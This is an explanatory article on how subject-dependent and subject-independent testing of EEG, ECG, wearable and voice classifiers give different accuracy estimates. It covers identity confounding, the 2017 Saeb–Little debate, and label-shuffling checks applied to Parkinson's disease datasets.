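# Testing medical deep learning on seen and unseen patients: what subject-dependent and subject-independent validation of physiological-signal classifiers can show

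## Testing on patients seen in training and on unseen patients

A physiological signal is a measurement of the body over time, such as the electrical activity of the brain recorded at the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), the electrical activity of the heart recorded at the skin (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), the sound of a voice, or the movement or pulse recorded by a wristband. Researchers train deep neural networks, models with many layers of adjustable numbers, to sort these signals into medical categories, such as Alzheimer's disease or no Alzheimer's disease, seizure or no seizure, and normal or abnormal heartbeat.

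Researchers test a physiological-signal classifier on recordings that were not used to train it. These can come from people, called subjects, whose other recordings were used in training (a subject-dependent test) or from subjects with no recordings in the training data (a subject-independent test). Subject-dependent tests often give much higher scores, but those scores do not predict how well the classifier will do on a new patient.

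### From a recording to training data

Networks need many examples, and recordings of patients are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers cut each recording into pieces. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. The data came from 98 people at a memory clinic, 49 with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Each person sat with open eyes for five minutes while 19 electrodes each took 250 readings a second. The researchers cut the signal into two-second pieces, each a grid of 500 by 19 numbers. Five minutes gives at most 150 pieces, so 98 people yield up to 14,700. The model treats each piece, called a record, as a separate example labelled with the diagnosis of the person it came from.

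Sometimes the label belongs to an event instead. The same paper's second dataset contains about 128 hours of EEG from 14 people with epilepsy, in which a clinician had marked 47 seizures. Records from the same person can therefore have different labels, "seizure" or "no seizure". In ECG work a record is often a single heartbeat. For example, in *A Cascaded Quantized Spiking Neural Network for Real-Time ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, Banjo and Ghoraani (2026) take 180 readings centred on each beat's main peak and label the beat by type.

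Cutting multiplies the records and leaves the number of people where it was. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a rule of thumb for how much independent evidence remains:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here N is the number of records, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between records of the same person. With 600 EEG records, 20 from each of 30 people, and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives about 48. As ρ approaches 1, the result falls to 30, the number of people. Since ρ is rarely known, they advise counting people rather than records whenever the claim is about new people.

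### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide their records into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the numbers inside the model, and the validation set to make choices about the model, such as when to stop training or which of several designs to keep. They use the test set to measure how well the finished model performs. "Validation" is also the usual word for testing as a whole. Baygin and colleagues stress that a set used to make any of these choices can no longer serve as a fair test, whatever it is called. Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training or selection.

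When data are scarce, using one fixed test set wastes them. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the data into parts, often five or ten, and training a new model for each part, with that part left out as the test set. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, each part is all the data from one person, so a study of 30 people requires training 30 models.

Studies report their results as a few standard figures. Accuracy is the share of all records, or people, that the classifier gets right. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it clears. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier flags 68 of 100 cases and clears 96 of 100 non-cases, so its sensitivity is 68%, its specificity 96% and its accuracy 82%. Accuracy shifts with the mix of cases and non-cases in the test set, even when sensitivity and specificity stay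 the same.

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means every case scores higher than every non-case. In the constructed example, the AUROC is 0.934.

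### Three ways to split one dataset

Suppose a study has six records from each of six people, three with a disease and three without. The records are numbered in the order they were recorded. The researchers train on 24 records and test on the other 12. The table lists the test records under three splits.

| Person | Disease | Random records | Whole subjects | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
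| A | yes | 2, 5 | none | 5, 6 |
| B | yes | 1, 3, 6 | none | 5, 6 |
| C | yes | 4 | 1 to 6 | 5, 6 |
| D | no | 2, 6 | none | 5, 6 |
| E | no | 3 | none | 5, 6 |
| F | no | 1, 4, 5 | 1 to 6 | 5, 6 |

All three are 24/12 splits, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only the ratio. Under the random split, the model is tested on A's record 2 after training on A's records 1, 3, 4 and 6. Under the whole-subject split, it is tested on C and F after training on no records from either. Under the time-ordered split, it trains on each subject's first four records and is tested on the last two.

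The names vary by field. *MedMamba* (2026), a paper on classifying medical time series, uses *subject-dependent* and *subject-independent*. Researchers who work with wearables and smartphones tend to write *record-wise* and *subject-wise*, and Brookshire and colleagues write *segment-based* and *subject-based*. ECG papers such as *Multiscale Feature Enhancement and Bidirectional Temporal Dependency Networks for Arrhythmia Classification* use *intra-patient* and *inter-patient*. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) uses a related term, *intra-subject*, for dividing each driver's own records among training, validation and test sets to see how the model does on "a calibrated, known individual". Readers can't tell from any of the names for subject-dependent testing whether the training records came before the test records.

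With realistic numbers of records, a random split puts practically everyone in both the training and test sets. If each person has 300 records, which is ten minutes of EEG in two-second pieces, and each record has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, then on average 240 of a person's records go to training and 60 to the test set, give or take about seven. A person is absent from training only if all 300 records land in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹⁰. Even with ten records per person, it is one in ten million. Averaging over many random splits doesn't solve this problem, and Baygin and colleagues warn that a stable estimate can still be the answer to the wrong question.

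### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a small example in which a classifier has to tell from walking speed whether someone has Parkinson's disease. Each of the four subjects walks at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

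If the test holds out one whole person at a time, the model learns from the other three a cut-off speed below which it classifies a walker as ill. With the slow healthy person held out, it trains on a healthy walker at 1.0 and patients at 0.6 and 0.2. The natural cut-off is about 0.8, so it classifies the healthy person at 0.4 as a patient. With the faster patient held out, it trains on healthy walkers at 1.0 and 0.4 and a patient at 0.2. The cut-off drops to about 0.3, so it classifies the patient at 0.6 as healthy. The model can classify the other two correctly because they have the highest and lowest speeds. Accuracy is roughly 50%, the same as guessing.

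Now each person contributes ten records, and the records are split at random. When the model classifies a record from the healthy person who walks at 0.4, it can use that person's other records, which are all at 0.4 and labelled healthy. No patient walks at that speed. The other three people can be classified in the same way, so accuracy is 100%, even though the people, their speeds and their diagnoses have not changed.

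The contrast is greater with a more flexible model, such as a classifier that copies the label of the nearest speed in its training data. It is always right on the random split but always wrong when whole people are held out, because each of the four then has a nearest neighbour with the opposite diagnosis.

Identity confounding occurs when a model learns who the subject is and, through that, the subject's label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) introduce the term in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, and describe sensor data as carrying "digital fingerprints" of the people who supplied them. These fingerprints can be non-biological too, as *MedMamba* lists sensor placement as well as physiological baselines among the things that a person's records share. In sleep medicine, each patient may contribute a single night.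 *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) points out that the diagnosis is constant within a recording, so a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the night.

In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) trained a classifier to tell 63 people apart by their EEG, without using any diagnoses. Of these people, 33 had major depression and 30 were healthy controls. Converting the classifier's identity predictions into those people's diagnoses separated patients from controls perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. An ordinary depression classifier on the same recordings scored 1.000 under a random split and 0.959 with whole people held out. The recordings therefore probably contain a signal that is associated with depression and carries over to new people. The random split could not have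 shown this, because a model trained without diagnoses does just as well there.

This shortcut fails when the label describes an event such as a seizure, because identifying the patient is not enough to determine whether a record contains one. Subject-dependent validation can still produce high scores. Brookshire and colleagues suggest two reasons. Segments of the same seizure may appear in both the training and test sets, and the model may learn how seizures look in these particular patients rather than in patients generally.

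### What each test estimates

Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) give the formal version in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a three-part commentary on the paper with the walking speeds. In the second part, Gaël Varoquaux treats the subject as a separate variable and asks whether to average over that variable or hold it fixed when computing the expected error.

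Write s for a subject, x for a record, y for its true label, f(x) for the model's answer, and L for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For new patients the quantity of interest is

$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid s}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]\Big]$$

The inner average runs over the records of one person, and the outer one over people from the population, none of whom helped to train f. Statisticians call this error marginal with respect to the subject. For the follow-up of a known patient the outer average disappears:

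$$\text{Err}_{\text{known}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid s}\big[L(y, f_s(x))\big]$$

This is the error conditional on subject s, where the model f_s was trained on earlier data from s. Varoquaux also averages both errors over the training sets a study might have drawn, which is why cross-validation repeats the split. In the walking example, with the cut-off rule, the inner averages for the four held-out people are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the marginal error is 0.5. Once the model has seen all four people, the conditional error is 0 for each of them. Both numbers are correct, but only the marginal error is informative about how the model would perform on a fifth person.

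Under the formula, estimating the marginal error requires keeping all of a person's data on one side of the split, while estimating the conditional error requires putting some on each side. In the marginal case, a plain average over records gives a subject with 1,000 records ten times the weight of one with 100. Baygin and colleagues recommend also reporting the average over people when the counts differ.

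### Which clinical question each split answers

A doctor who wants help diagnosing a newly referred patient has no labelled recordings of that patient, so only a subject-independent test applies. The same is true of screening, but there the test subjects should resemble the people invited, who mostly have no symptoms, and the same small proportion of them should be ill.

In monitoring, by contrast, a person with epilepsy or an irregular heartbeat may wear a device for months, and the device's model can learn from the first days of recordings. The test that matches this use trains the model on a person's earlier records and tests it on later ones. Banjo and Ghoraani defend their subject-dependent test on the grounds that they intend a personal heart monitor that its maker calibrates to one wearer. They put 80% of each patient's beats of every type in the training set and the rest in the test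 set, which matches the intended use provided the 80% come first in time. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), on measuring blood pressure from a finger ring, states the general principle that whether a split counts as leakage depends on the claim that researchers use it to support.

The time-ordered split makes sense only for labels that can change, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure or mood. If the label is a lasting diagnosis, a patient's earlier records have the same label as the later ones, and a gap of months between training and test does not remove the patterns that identify the patient. In another dataset, Ugail and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 15 people from one day's EEG, and it still reached 75% accuracy on EEG recorded 199 days later, where chance is under 7%.

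The terms "diagnosis" and "prognosis" don't reliably indicate which split to use. Saeb and colleagues pair diagnosis with whole-subject splits and prognosis with splits by time. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, suggest nearly the reverse, with record-wise splits for diagnosis at a given clinical encounter and subject-wise splits for prognosis. It is safer to base the choice on whether the model will have labelled data from the patient when it is used.

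A random split of records matches none of these uses. It doesn't test the model on new patients, because the model has already trained on other records from the same people. It doesn't represent monitoring either, since the training set contains records from after the moment of the test, which a device worn by a patient would not have. In their reply within the 2017 commentary, Saeb and his co-authors describe this as detecting a disease with future knowledge of the patient's state.

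Random splitting can also put two nearly identical windows of signal, recorded a few seconds apart, on opposite sides of the split between training and test data. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) avoids most of this by cutting each child's session into five continuous blocks and testing on one block at a time. In four of the five rounds, though, the model still trains on data recorded after the test block.

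The effect of training on a test trial's neighbours varies. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for a technique that tracks blood oxygen in the brain with light, compared shuffled trials with continuous blocks for ten models, testing within the same person. Using blocks lowered accuracy by only about one point overall, mostly in four outlying tasks, and hardly changed the ranking of the models. This offers some reassurance for studies of this kind. However, it does not show how models perform on new patients, and because each block took its turn as the test set, it also does not show how they perform when trained only on earlier data.

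*Take it Personally* (2026), a study of detecting emotions from a pulse sensor, splits each participant's data by full days in time order and tests models on the later days. One model is trained without any data from the participant, another on the participant's earlier days along with everyone else's data, and a third on the participant's earlier days alone.

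## Wearable sensors: the 2017 study and the dispute over its remedy

The walking-speed example involves four imaginary people, but in the same paper Saeb and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on real smartphone recordings and on simulated patients. They concluded that researchers who build diagnostic models should hold out whole subjects. Max Little, one of the paper's peer reviewers, accepted that a model can recognise people instead of disease but argued that holding out subjects was the wrong remedy. Later studies draw on his argument when they describe subject-independent results as too low.

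### Recognising activities from a smartphone

The recordings came from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, going upstairs, and going downstairs. The phone's sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and each record summarises 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers. The 10,299 records, about 343 per person, are spread roughly evenly over the six activities.

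Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest of 50 decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different part of the data, and the forest classifies by a vote among the trees. They varied the number of people and the number of parts into which they divided the data for cross-validation, and repeated the procedure 100 times with newly chosen people and splits.

| People in the study | Parts | People in each training set when whole subjects are held out | Error, whole subjects held out | Error, random records |
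|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 27% | about 2% |
| 30 | 2 | 15 | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 | 30 | 29 | about 7% | about 2% |

With two people and two parts, the model trains on about 343 records in both tests. In the subject-independent test, it trains on all of one person's records and classifies the other person's. In the subject-dependent test, it trains on half of each person's records. The amount of training data therefore can't explain why the error is 27% in the first test and 2% in the second. The subject-dependent error also hardly changes as the number of people rises from 2 to 30, although records of only two people climbing stairs must provide much less information about how strangers climb them.

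As with seizures, recognising the person does not reveal the label, because everyone performed all six activities. But a random split lets the model learn how each person walks or sits. This is useful if the user first records a few minutes of each activity, in which case an error rate of a few per cent may be realistic. For someone who has just installed the app, the relevant error rate is about 7%.

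Some of the gap in such studies comes from records that lie close together in time. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) examined this using body-worn motion sensor recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness activities. It reported F1 scores, which equal accuracy as computed there. With separate windows of signal, holding out whole people lowered the scores of the two best classifiers by 10% on average. With overlapping windows, where each five-second window shares 4.8 seconds with the one before, it lowered them by 16%. The overlap did not improve scores on new people. Two simpler classifiers, which describe each activity by averages over everyone, did worse overall but scored about the same whether or not whole people were held out, presumably because they can't store individual habits.

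### A simulation with a known answer

To find out which properties of the data open the gap, Saeb and colleagues generated artificial patients from an equation:

$$y = a\beta + bu + cv + d\varepsilon$$

Here y is a measured value, not a label. It is the value of one feature in one record from one subject, and it has four components:

- $a\beta$ is the effect of the disease. β is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy subject, and a was 0.5, so the two groups differ by 1 on average.
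- $bu$ is a trait of the subject, such as a naturally slow walk. For each feature it is a random number that stays the same in all of that subject's records.
- $cv$ is variation within the subject, with a new random number for every feature of every record.
- $d\varepsilon$ is an offset for each feature that all subjects share, with d set to 0.1.

Each simulated study had between 4 and 32 subjects, half of them ill, with 10 features and 100 records per subject. The researchers varied b and c from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. For each setting, they trained a random forest on half of the data and tested it on the other half, and repeated this ten times.

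Suppose that b is 2 and c is 0. Subjects differ a lot from each other, but all 100 records of any one subject are identical. Under a random split, nearly every test record has exact copies in the training set with the right diagnosis attached, so the error is practically zero. For a new subject, the best possible rule is to average the ten features and see which group's mean is closer. The chance that this rule gives the wrong answer is

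$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{b^2+c^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.79) \approx 21\%$$

where N is the number of features and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If b is 0 and c is 2 instead, the formula gives 21% again. But now subjects have no traits of their own, so having seen a subject before is no help, and the two tests give about the same error.

The simulations followed this pattern. With few subjects, raising b alone left the error low under the random split but sharply increased it when the test subjects were new. Raising c also increased the error, especially for new subjects. The gap in error between the two kinds of split narrowed as the number of subjects grew, because each person is harder to identify in a larger group, but it did not disappear.

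Because the data were simulated, the researchers could also measure the error on new subjects directly. They generated ten more subjects from the same equation and ran the trained models on them. The subject-independent estimate was close to the error on these new subjects and changed with it as the number of training subjects changed. The subject-dependent estimate was far too low.

The type of model also matters. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) describes a similar simulation with groups of survey respondents and a linear model, which has little capacity to memorise groups. Random splitting raised the AUROC by only 0.011 when 39% of the variation in the underlying risk score lay between groups, and by 0.024 when 62% did. Holding out whole groups gave nearly the correct AUROC throughout.

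### Little's objection

Little starts from the theory of cross-validation, which assumes that all records are independent draws from one distribution. A random split preserves this assumption in both parts of the data, but a split by subject may violate it because a record's values depend partly on which subject it came from.

He proposes a mixture model, which generates each record by choosing a person at random and then drawing at random from that person's own distribution. Records from the same person resemble each other, and a flexible classifier can use the resemblance to recognise people. Yet every record is still an independent draw from the same overall mixture, so a random split is valid under this model. A subject split, which holds out one person, is not valid because the training data then lack one component of the mixture and the test data contain only that component. The two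 sets follow different distributions, so the measured error need not approach the true error for the mixture, however many records the study has.

To support the model, Little used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, he compared each person's values with everyone else's, and the distributions differed significantly for every person. But the correlation between successive recordings of the same person averaged only 0.06. He took this to mean that a person's recordings are effectively independent of each other, which removes the main reason for splitting by subject.

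He offered another explanation for the 2017 results. If the held-out person shows the disease in a way that nobody else in the study does, no model could learn that part of the pattern from the training data. The model then underfits, meaning that it misses a relationship present in the full data. On this view, the gap between the two tests might come from subject-independent errors that are too high rather than subject-dependent errors that are too low.

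Little argues that the real fault is the confound, which researchers should find and remove, and that changing the split does not do this. He imagines a study in which all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients. Signs of ageing would still separate the groups among new subjects, so splitting by subject would not fix the problem, and readers might trust the result more because the researchers had followed the recommended procedure. He suggests running both tests and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a warning.

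### The replies

In their reply, Saeb and his co-authors wrote that a diagnostic model has to work on new people, so only the test on unseen subjects is suitable. They argued that with a random split and a small study, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length. If a study recruits at random from the target population, they wrote, an unseen subject is in practice equivalent to a future patient. They granted that a random split does no harm when the model cannot learn the differences between subjects, but said they had never seen such a case in years of work with biomedical data.

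They did concede that even a subject-independent figure can be too good in a small study, because developers see how their model does on the test subjects and adjust it. Little's concern was the opposite, that such a figure can be too pessimistic.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, took a middle position. He agreed with Little that changing the split can measure the impact of a confound but cannot fix it, and that trying to remove a confound by design can make a model underfit. His example is a model that estimates age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the model might be detecting movement. Liem and colleagues checked this by testing on a subset of people in whom age and movement were unrelated. Training on such a subset would have been a mistake, because it would have left less data and produced a model whose age estimates were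 easily distorted by movement.

However, Varoquaux agreed with Saeb that researchers should choose the split according to the intended use, which determines whether the marginal or the conditional error matters. Statisticians had already made the same distinction. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) classes leaving out a whole cluster as a marginal criterion and leaving out a single observation as a conditional one.

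### Where the next record comes from

Little's mixture contains a fixed set of people, so future records come from people already in the study. A diagnostic clinic sees new patients, whose distributions are not part of the mixture.

The difference also settles whether records are independent. Write a feature value as $x_{sr} = \mu_s + e_{sr}$, where μ is the person's own average and e is independent noise. If the people are fixed, each μ is a constant and the records are independent, as Little says. If the study drew its people from a population, μ is random, and any two records of one person share it:

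$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_{s1}, x_{s2}) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_s) > 0$$

Little's correlation of 0.06 can't be used to tell which of these descriptions is right. It measures whether a person's successive recordings rise and fall together around that person's average. Because the calculation subtracts that average, the result would be near zero in both cases. Little also found that every person's distribution differed from the rest, which suggests that the next patient's will differ too, and a test meant for new patients ought to include that difference.

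Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove a general condition. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate when the held-out data relate to the training data in the same way as future data will:

$$P(\text{held-out},\ \text{training}) = P(\text{future},\ \text{training})$$

A random split meets this condition when the future records come from the same people, and Rabinowicz and Rosset cite Little's commentary on this point. They also criticise the common habit of rejecting random splits whenever records are correlated. When the future records come from new people, a random split violates the condition, and in their simulations it underestimated the error. Little's argument therefore holds for known patients, but only for records from random moments in the same period. The theorem does not cover later records, which matters for monitoring.

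The wrong split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Rabinowicz and Rosset used a shop's sales records to predict how much a customer would spend on a purchase, training three models on 100 customers and testing them on 900 others. The model that predicted best for the new customers used only the product category, but random splitting favoured one that also used personal details such as age and gender, which stay the same across all of a customer's purchases.

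Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the condition to classification and deep networks and propose a correction for the score from a random split. Their derivation assumes that the input features are independent draws and that the grouping affects only the outcomes. Sensor features that identify a person violate this assumption, so the correction cannot readily replace holding out subjects for these data.

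In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) tested Little's own model by simulating 20 people, 13 labelled as patients and 7 as controls. Each person's records were independent draws around a personal average. The disease had no effect on the data, so no classifier could be expected to beat an AUROC of 0.5 on new people. A random forest reached 0.89 under a random split. The random split therefore makes a worthless diagnostic test look good, even though Little is right that the records in this model are independent once the people are fixed.

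The same paper introduces a check that works on real data. The researchers shuffle the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's records the same new label, and then retrain and retest the model. The new labels are unrelated to the disease, so if the scores stay above chance across many shuffles, the model must be recognising people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applies the check to recordings of children's movements. With random splits, classifiers scored above chance on shuffled diagnoses, and a classifier trained to identify the child was right every time. The check is a more direct version of Little's suggestion to compare the two splits, since a gap between their scores doesn't by itself show what caused it.

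### When a test on unseen people is too pessimistic

Underfitting does occur in small studies, but testing on unseen people reveals it rather than causing it. If a model trained on 20 people misses a form of the disease that the 21st person has, it will miss that form in the clinic as well. In a 2019 paper, Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting when they tried to detect Parkinson's disease from the way people tap on a phone screen. With 22 people, the subject-independent results were weak and varied a lot from one split to the next, but with 290 people the problem largely went away. They concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the gap between the two tests.

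A subject-independent test can slightly overestimate error because cross-validation trains models on fewer people than the final model will use. Let E(n) be the average error on new people of a model trained on n people. Splitting 30 people into halves estimates E(15), and holding out one person at a time estimates E(29), but the developer will release a model trained on all 30, with error E(30). In the smartphone data, E(15) was 9% and E(29) was about 7%, so using halves raised the estimated error by about two percentage points. Holding out one person at a time nearly eliminates this effect, and the error is still more than three times the 2% from random splits.

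*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) analyses a less obvious flaw in holding out one case at a time. Suppose a study has 15 patients and 15 controls. Holding out a patient leaves 14 patients among the 29 people in the training set (48%), while holding out a control leaves 15 (52%). Many models lean towards the average of their training labels, so they give patients slightly lower scores than controls. This lowers an AUROC calculated from the pooled scores of all the rounds.

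In simulations by Austin and colleagues on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48. The remedy is to drop one randomly chosen training case with the opposite label to the held-out case, so that the training set has the same class balance in every round. This raised the AUROC of four published medical models by 0.005 to 0.021. They found the same effect when holding out several cases at a time, though it weakened as the held-out group grew. Holding out a whole person also shifts the balance, because all of that person's records carry the same diagnosis.

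These effects are specific and mostly small or avoidable, so they don't support a general rule that subject-independent tests underestimate performance. Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021) nevertheless state such a rule in *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*. They call it best practice to run both tests, because they take the record-wise figure to be too high and the subject-wise figure too low. Their source is the 2019 paper by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, which recommends subject splits and warns against record splits.

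Chopra and colleagues took three blood samples from each of 24 minipigs in the week after irradiation and used gene activity to predict which animals would survive. Their best subject-independent accuracy was about 95%. They call subject-independent figures conservative, but they chose how many genes to use by comparing accuracy on the same test splits, which raises the result.

Researchers also use "underfitting" for results that merely vary. *S2 Heart Sound Detects Aortic Valve Calcification Independent of Hemodynamic Changes*, a study of mice, applies it to a classifier whose accuracy depended on which animals were in the training set. Such variation makes the accuracy estimate uncertain, and the estimate could as easily be too high as too low.

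### Confounds that survive a subject split

Little's warning about age has proved well founded. In mPower, the smartphone study that supplied the tapping data, the controls were younger than the people with Parkinson's disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared only patients and controls of matching age, because otherwise they could not have told whether their model was detecting the disease or the age group. Holding out subjects would not have solved this, since the held-out subjects have the same age gap as the rest. The error rate measured on them would be right for future groups with that gap, but a doctor usually has to distinguish ill from healthy people of the same age.

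## Parkinson's disease from voice and smartphone recordings

Parkinson's disease impairs the control of movement, including the movements that produce the voice. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers to detect it from a few seconds of a held vowel, from tapping on a phone screen, and from walking. Each person's diagnosis is the same in all of their recordings, so these classifiers are vulnerable to identity confounding.

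### The public datasets

Much of this research uses the same few collections of recordings.

| Dataset | People | Records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Parkinson's | 24 patients, 8 controls | 195 voice samples, 6 or 7 each | diagnosis |
| UCI multiple sound recordings | 20 patients, 20 controls | 1,040 voice samples, 26 each | diagnosis |
| UCI telemonitoring | 42 patients | 5,875 voice samples, about 140 each | severity score |
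| mPower, voice task | 5,826 people | 65,022 voice samples, about 11 each on average | diagnosis |

The first three are in a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). In the smallest, which covers 32 people, each sample is a held "ah" summarised in 22 numbers, such as how much the pitch and loudness fluctuate. Max Little, who later objected to holding out subjects, led a 2009 study of this data that reported about 91% accuracy, compared with 75% from calling everyone a patient. Other researchers have since reported 99% and even 100%. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (2017) notes that many such studies did not specify whether they had kept each person's recordings together, and casts doubt on the highest figures.

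*The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) describes mPower, a study run entirely through an iPhone app. The study opened to adults in the United States in March 2015, according to *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity*. Participants reported whether they had a professional diagnosis, and the app offered them daily tasks such as saying "aaah" for ten seconds or tapping with two fingers. The number of voice samples in the table comes from *Parkinson's disease severity clustering based on tapping activity on mobile device*.

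### Shuffling diagnoses between people

The 2019 paper by Chaibub Neto and colleagues provides a way to measure how much of a score under a random split could come from recognising people. The procedure is:

1. Divide the records at random into a training half and a test half, and keep this division throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
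3. Train a new model on the training records with their new labels.
4. Test it on the other half, counting an answer as correct if it matches the new label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and compare the results with the score on the real diagnoses.

Their illustration has eight people with two records each. Persons 1 to 4 are patients and persons 5 to 8 are controls. In one shuffle of the labels, persons 2 and 3 become "controls", persons 5 and 8 become "patients", and the others keep their labels. Each group now contains two real patients and two real controls, so signs of Parkinson's disease can't separate the groups. But if one of person 5's records is in the training half, the model can learn that this voice has the label "patient" and apply it to person 5's other record. A model that matches voices perfectly gets all eight test records right.

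The scores on shuffled diagnoses therefore show how well the model can do only by recognizing people. If all of each test person's recordings were held out of training instead, the model would have no earlier recording of that person to match, and the AUROC would average about 0.5.

A model can learn to recognize both individual patients and the disease, so it may have learned the disease even if it scores high on shuffled diagnoses. To check, the researchers count the shuffles on which the model scores at least as high as it does on the real diagnoses. If there are very few, the model has probably learned something about the disease too.

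Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tried the test on simulated records that were not independent. As in their simulation of Little's model, the disease had no effect, but each person's values drifted slowly, so neighbouring records were alike. The AUROC was 0.80 under a random split and 0.57 when whole people were held out. Under the random split, the median AUROC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.77, so recognition of individuals explained nearly all of the 0.80. When they added a disease effect, the AUROC with the real diagnoses was 0.97 under the random split and 0.95 on new people. Recognition still raised the AUROC with shuffled diagnoses, but the AUROC with the real diagnoses was now clearly higher.

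They then applied the test to mPower recordings from 11 male patients and 11 age-matched male controls, who had each contributed at least 100 records. The classifier was a random forest that used either 13 voice features or 41 tapping features.

For voice, the AUROC was 0.952 with the real diagnoses, and the median with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954. About 58% of shuffles scored at least as high as the real diagnoses. The 0.952 is therefore no evidence that Parkinson's disease leaves a trace in these voices, even though it would be excellent for a diagnostic test by the usual standards of the field. Such a trace may still exist, but recognizing the speakers had already brought the score close to 1, which left little room for the disease to raise it.

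Tapping gave a better result, with only 1.4% of shuffles of the diagnoses matching the score on the real ones, so the model had probably learned something about the disease as well as about the people. When whole people were held out, 5.5% of shuffles matched the real score for tapping and 72% did for voice.

The researchers repeated the analysis with more people, and the AUROC for voice under the random split fell as the number of people rose from 22 to 42 and then 240. A model that was learning the disease should improve with more patients, but recognizing individuals gets harder. Having fewer records per person in the larger groups also made recognition harder. With 240 people, the model began to pick up signs of the disease under the random split, but after training on 120 people it still could not diagnose new people from their voices.

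The shuffled scores were also centred well above 0.5 in both UCI diagnosis datasets, but they varied more from shuffle to shuffle because the test sets were smaller.

The test needs one fixed label per person, so it doesn't directly apply to seizures or to severity scores that change over time. It also can't detect confounding by age or sex.

### Voices from 424 smartphone users

Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, used a larger group from mPower, with 212 patients and 212 controls matched by age and sex. Each person contributed two recordings, and patients who took medication recorded theirs before a dose. The researchers set aside a third of the people for a final test and compared cross-validation by record with cross-validation by subject on the rest.

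A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, had an estimated accuracy of about 73.5% when the data were split by record and 62% to 63% when they were split by subject. Both estimates were higher than its accuracy on the people the researchers had set aside, the record-wise estimate by about 20 percentage points and the subject-wise estimate by about 10. For a random forest, the record-wise estimate was off by more than 25 points and the subject-wise estimate by about 3.

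These gaps would put the support vector machine's accuracy on new people at roughly 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cross-validation by subject therefore gave a much closer estimate, though it was still off by about 10 points. Chance could explain part of that difference, since the final test included only about 140 people. The choice of model settings could also contribute, if the researchers made it using the same people as in cross-validation.

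Tougui and colleagues attribute the advantage of record-wise testing to recognition of people, but overlap between records may also have contributed. They divided 848 recordings into 4,926 records, each a four-second window starting two seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring records share half of their sound. Similar overlap also widened the gap in the fitness recordings.

### The 2026 audit of diagnosis from voice

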